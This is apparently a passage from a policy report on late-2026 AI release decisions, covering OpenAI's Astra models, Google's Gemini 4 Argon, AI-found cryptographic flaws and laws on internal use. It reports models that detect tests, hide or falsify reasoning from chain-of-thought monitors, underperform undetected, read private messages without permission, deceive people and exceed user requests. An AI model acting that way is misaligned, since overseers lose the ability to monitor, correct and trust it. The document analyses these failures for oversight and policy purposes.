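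OpenAI had the same difficulty in the replayed coding tasks, where Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent. After OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

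OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The system card reports that Astra's contained less incriminating information than its predecessor's, which makes the other results harder to interpret. Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and could solve harder tasks without writing any. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had judged misconduct in the replayed tasks from the chain of thought, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could come from less revealing reasoning. This is less of a concern for the planted-target and message-board tests, because their results depend on what the model did.

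OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would have to get better at monitoring such models. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that a model isn't necessarily reliable just because no failures have been observed.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

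OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

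Both faults concern the model's own behavior, not misuse, so vetting users would not have solved the problem. Internal use would not have been a safe alternative either. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe whether a model stayed "in the company" or went to users.

GPT-6 Astra had shown the same kinds of fault less than a month earlier. It read private messages with a key it had no clear permission to use, and in some of Apollo's follow-up questions it repeated false claims to a person. The released and cancelled models therefore appear to differ only in degree, and OpenAI's statement that the cancelled model "didn't quite meet the bar" does not specify the bar. OpenAI published a long list of comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and an older model. A similar list for GPT-6.1 Astra would let outsiders see whether it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, worse than even GPT-5.6 Sol, or short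 of a standard that OpenAI had since raised.

The cancellation was probably a smaller loss for OpenAI than it might seem. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so the company gave up an improvement but kept its main product. It also did not retreat from agents that work without supervision. The day after it confirmed the cancellation, it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", a product made of always-on agents that run on that model.

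Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disliked how it was made. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but wanted independent oversight so that such choices did not depend on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step, arguing that companies' talk of slowing down changes little and that governments should set enforceable limits.

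Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair about a company's duty but less so about how safety is measured. Brakes have to pass tests that the manufacturer did not write, and buyers can find out what those tests require, whereas OpenAI wrote the tests, set the pass mark and announced the result. Baronchelli noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and that tests of a single agent can miss what happens when many agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

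Barez also argued that a repaired version would have to improve on tests other than the ones it had failed, because training a model to do better on those tests does not necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI already had a method for checking this, having written two tests after it trained GPT-6 Astra. Repeating that method with new tests for each version would be more convincing than showing that a retrained model passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

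### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind Program

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's new model on 30 September as a tool for programming, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". At that point, only selected defenders could use it. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they got it without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use.

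Google could do this quickly because it already had a list of vetted users. On 21 July it had offered a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners in a pilot, citing the technology's dual-use nature (Google DeepMind, 2026). On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program, which offered a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws, writes repairs and checks that they work. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners at the launch.

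Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, said the programme was meant to give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers can use similar abilities. Google gave priority to three groups: governments and their cybersecurity agencies; operators of essential services such as hospitals, telephone networks and power companies; and makers of software that many others depend on. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had come mostly from the third group, and operators of essential services had waited eight weeks.

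Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions of access. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the models for dual-use work such as simulated attacks that the target has authorised, taking programs apart to see how they work, and analysing malicious software, but only for defence or academic research. Only a partner's own security staff may use the models, and the partner must require phishing-resistant logins and track each user's activity. Partners may not share or resell access.

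As with Glasswing, the weak point is a dishonest employee or stolen account at a trusted organisation. The risk grows with the number of partners, though a longer list also protects more hospitals and power companies. If each partner had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious abuse per year, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 5 per cent with 50 partners, roughly the size of the first Glasswing group, and about 48 per cent with 650. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the group that first received Argon may have been much smaller than the whole programme.

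Two of Google's procedures are relevant to a decision like this. Google DeepMind describes its Frontier Safety Framework as a set of protocols for detecting when a model, at any stage of its life, reaches defined levels of dangerous capability, and for planning countermeasures in advance. According to Google, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum then approves model releases, while applications built on the models go through separate reviews. A forum that approves releases has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, but its actual power depends on who sits on it and whether they can refuse a launch that senior executives want.

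Google said in what order it would widen access to Argon but gave no timetable. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported on 1 October that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, added that customers who pay to build on Google's models and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan would be next, and that Google had not confirmed a general launch date. On 13 October, Google published a separate post on Argon's safety and security, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

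### Why the decisions differed

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest to explain, because it did not depend on what a criminal could do with the model. GPT-6 Astra and Argon are harder to compare. Google restricted Argon more tightly, but the public evidence does not show that Argon was the more dangerous model. OpenAI described complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, while Google pointed to a flaw in hospital software. These are different tasks, and the companies' scales cannot be converted into each other. A comparison would require the same tests on both models, with and without safeguards.

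Part of the contrast comes from when the companies announced their models. OpenAI held Astra back in August and opened it to paying customers soon after the launch. Google announced Argon first and then made the public wait, so Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) could report that a company was withholding its most powerful model. If Google had kept quiet until its public version was ready, Argon might have looked like an ordinary launch, but defenders would have lost their early access unless Google had given it to them in secret.

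Competition does not explain the difference well. OpenAI would have risked losing business by delaying Astra longer, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced model updates in the week of its release, but Google faced much the same market at the end of the month. Astra's release also gave Google only a weak argument that releasing its own model would add little risk. The public had been able to use a model rated Critical for several weeks by then, but OpenAI had kept Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for vetted users.

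The companies differed most clearly in what they held back. OpenAI split one model into a restricted public version and a more capable one for defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under that arrangement, the public's safety depends on refusals and classifiers that attackers can test every day. Google at first kept Argon from the public entirely, so safety depended on which partners it chose and how well they controlled their staff. Withholding the model is probably safer while it lasts, but it also denied Argon to people who wanted help with a spreadsheet or a small program. Astra's customers got that help within weeks of OpenAI's release decision, though the monitor might stop a long task halfway through.

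## Keeping models and findings inside the company, late 2026

The September decisions concerned models that companies had planned to sell. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also withholding a scientific discovery, and some of their employees wanted to keep the strongest models away from customers permanently.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. A large quantum computer could solve that problem and the one behind elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. The American standards institute NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different problems.

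Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

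The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules.

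*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks with the government began in the summer and that Google also took part, to a lesser extent. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and breaks foreign codes, issued a public warning urging operators of national security systems to speed up the change to post-quantum cryptography immediately (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, it and two other government offices said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, and that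 the price of Bitcoin plunged.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

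### What secrecy can protect

The Microsoft-led DNA team could keep quiet until a few software makers had repaired their products. A weak cryptographic algorithm is harder to repair, because everyone who uses it has to replace it. The companies therefore had to warn the public before the repair was complete, and they tried not to show attackers how to exploit the weakness.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a spy copies a patient's encrypted medical record today, the hospital switches to a safe standard in 2027, and the attack becomes practical in 2032. The spy can then read the old copy. Keeping the method secret for one more year would delay this until 2033, which helps little if the record is still sensitive in 2040. Secrecy better protects messages not yet sent, because it gives senders time to change systems.

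Anthropic published some of its cryptographic research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents, and the other applies to a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published another attack, on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption, that would need an impossibly large quantum computer. Anthropic seems to publish attacks that nobody can yet use and withhold those that threaten working systems. The distinction is reasonable, but a theoretical attack can become practical as research advances.

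The announcements also gave attackers some clues. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Even without that hint, a rival would have known from the announcements that a problem existed and that AI could find it.

Two companies had found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too. The Singapore Consensus estimates that downloadable models catch up with the most advanced ones within about a year, though it may take longer here because the companies used unreleased models. Secrecy could plausibly last until Anthropic and OpenAI finish changing their own systems in 2027. It is much less likely to last until the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for changing its highest-priority systems.

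### The reported request to pause

Accounts conflict over what the NSA asked for. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 8 December, the agency disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

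The companies did not announce a pause. In their statement, they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and cooperation with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people have good reason to trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If the companies stopped looking, adversaries could find the same weaknesses while defenders remained unaware. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that commercial interest.

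Goldwasser's argument is strongest if adversaries are likely to make the discovery themselves. Suppose a hostile government has a 50 per cent chance of finding a weakness within two years, and a separate 10 per cent chance of stealing it if an American company finds it first. The company's research raises the government's total chance from 50 to 55 per cent, a small increase in exchange for an early warning. If the government had only a 5 per cent chance of finding the weakness alone, the research would nearly triple its total chance, to 14.5 per cent. These invented figures show why the officials' fear of theft and her argument can both be reasonable. The independent discoveries at two companies suggest that the first case is more realistic, at least for adversaries with similar models.

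The companies had already found weaknesses by the time of the reported request. A pause could have stopped them from turning these into practical attacks or finding more, but thieves could still have stolen the existing findings. Limiting the work to a small team would mean fewer people could leak it. It would also give more influence to an agency that has its own reasons to keep a code-breaking method secret.

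### Employees' doubts about releasing stronger models

The debate about the companies' strongest models covers a much wider range of dangers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

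Mills's sources worried mainly about the models' own behaviour. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training. The sources said the most advanced ones also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it, which makes the cheating harder to catch. OpenAI had reported a milder form of this problem in GPT-6 Astra.

Some people in the debate wanted the companies to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Others wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profit before safety.

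An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources make it unlikely that the report reflects one disgruntled team, but they do not show how common the view is among thousands of employees. Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell how many had worked with the models. Public statements give the report some support. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

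### The case for internal use

A company that keeps a model internal denies it to nearly all outside attackers. They cannot try thousands of prompts to get past its refusals, collect its answers to train a copy, or build a business on it. In the formula for added harm, the share of attackers stopped is close to 1. No classifier on a public product is guaranteed to stop that many. The company can also still release the model later.

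The public can still get some of the benefits. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can study the proof without using the model. A company could also release repaired software or the design of a new drug, and some people told Mills that companies could offer products for science and business while keeping the underlying model private. Someone would have to review each result, since a model that can prove theorems can also find flaws in cryptography.

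Keeping a model internal also gives defenders time. If the model can break into common software, its developer can use it to find and report flaws in that software before anyone else has a similar tool. Project Glasswing offered much the same benefit while letting outside organisations choose what to examine, so keeping a model internal is clearly better only if the model is too dangerous even for vetted partners.

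### Its limits

The most serious problem is that the model itself could misbehave. It could tamper with the company's code or future models, and it may not stay inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Checks before internal use can miss problems, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model from customers leaves most of the danger in place if the main worry is that it will deceive its developers.

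Employees can misuse a model too. Some of them need versions that do not refuse, as did the people who tested how much Claude could help with biological weapons. A company can record their requests and require a colleague's approval for dangerous work, but the people who run those controls may know how to avoid them.

Theft becomes more attractive as the gap between internal and public models grows. Someone who steals a model that anyone can rent gains a copy without safeguards, but stealing a much stronger internal model also provides abilities that nobody outside the company has, including defenders. The most capable governments could probably manage such a theft, and VandeHei notes that the companies still secure and police themselves.

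A few companies would also gain power over everyone else. They could use the best models to design the next ones, beat competitors in other industries, or learn of weaknesses in systems the public depends on. In the cryptography case, a few companies and government agencies knew for months about a problem that affected people around the world. They seem to have used the time to prepare a warning, but outsiders had no say in how long the problem stayed secret.

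Outsiders would also find it harder to check what a company says about its models. They cannot probe an internal model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, unless the company invites them. The company could exaggerate the danger to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation. If a model were never released, reviewers would have no evidence of how the public uses it and could not correct their guesses about attackers.

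These limitations make internal use better as a temporary measure than as a permanent policy. It works well against misuse while defenders repair their systems or the company improves its safeguards, but it does little about the behaviour that worried most of Mills's sources. Not training the model would prevent that danger, but only at the company that stops. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the proposal. Such limits would answer the objection that a more careless rival would continue.

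### What the law requires

Recent laws have begun to cover internal use, mostly by requiring companies to write plans and reports. The table compares the main rules in California, New York and the European Union.

| Rules | Internal use | Release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish how they manage the risks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments | They publish a report on each new model by the time of release | None |
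| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | None |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The code covers development, but the Act mainly concerns models on the European market | Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

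SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a capable model trained with less computing would not be covered. Covered developers must explain how they assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They normally send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, but the state does not have to publish them.

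The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models escaping control. If a person used a model's cryptographic discovery to steal secrets, the theft would not clearly fit any of them.

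California cannot order a company to withhold a model, but it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company releases a model that its framework says it won't release, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The company can also change its framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

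SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Employees who talk to journalists do not have the same protection, which may help explain why Mills's sources stayed anonymous.

New York came closer to prohibiting some releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

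The European code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains the most direct promise about withholding. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. The AI Act binds all four when they offer models in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a demand to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers would be much less useful against an American company that kept its model for its own staff in California.

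The US government used its export powers to block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a practice he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or the legal authority for these decisions. If his account is right, the public cannot always tell whether a company chose to withhold a model or the government made it do so.
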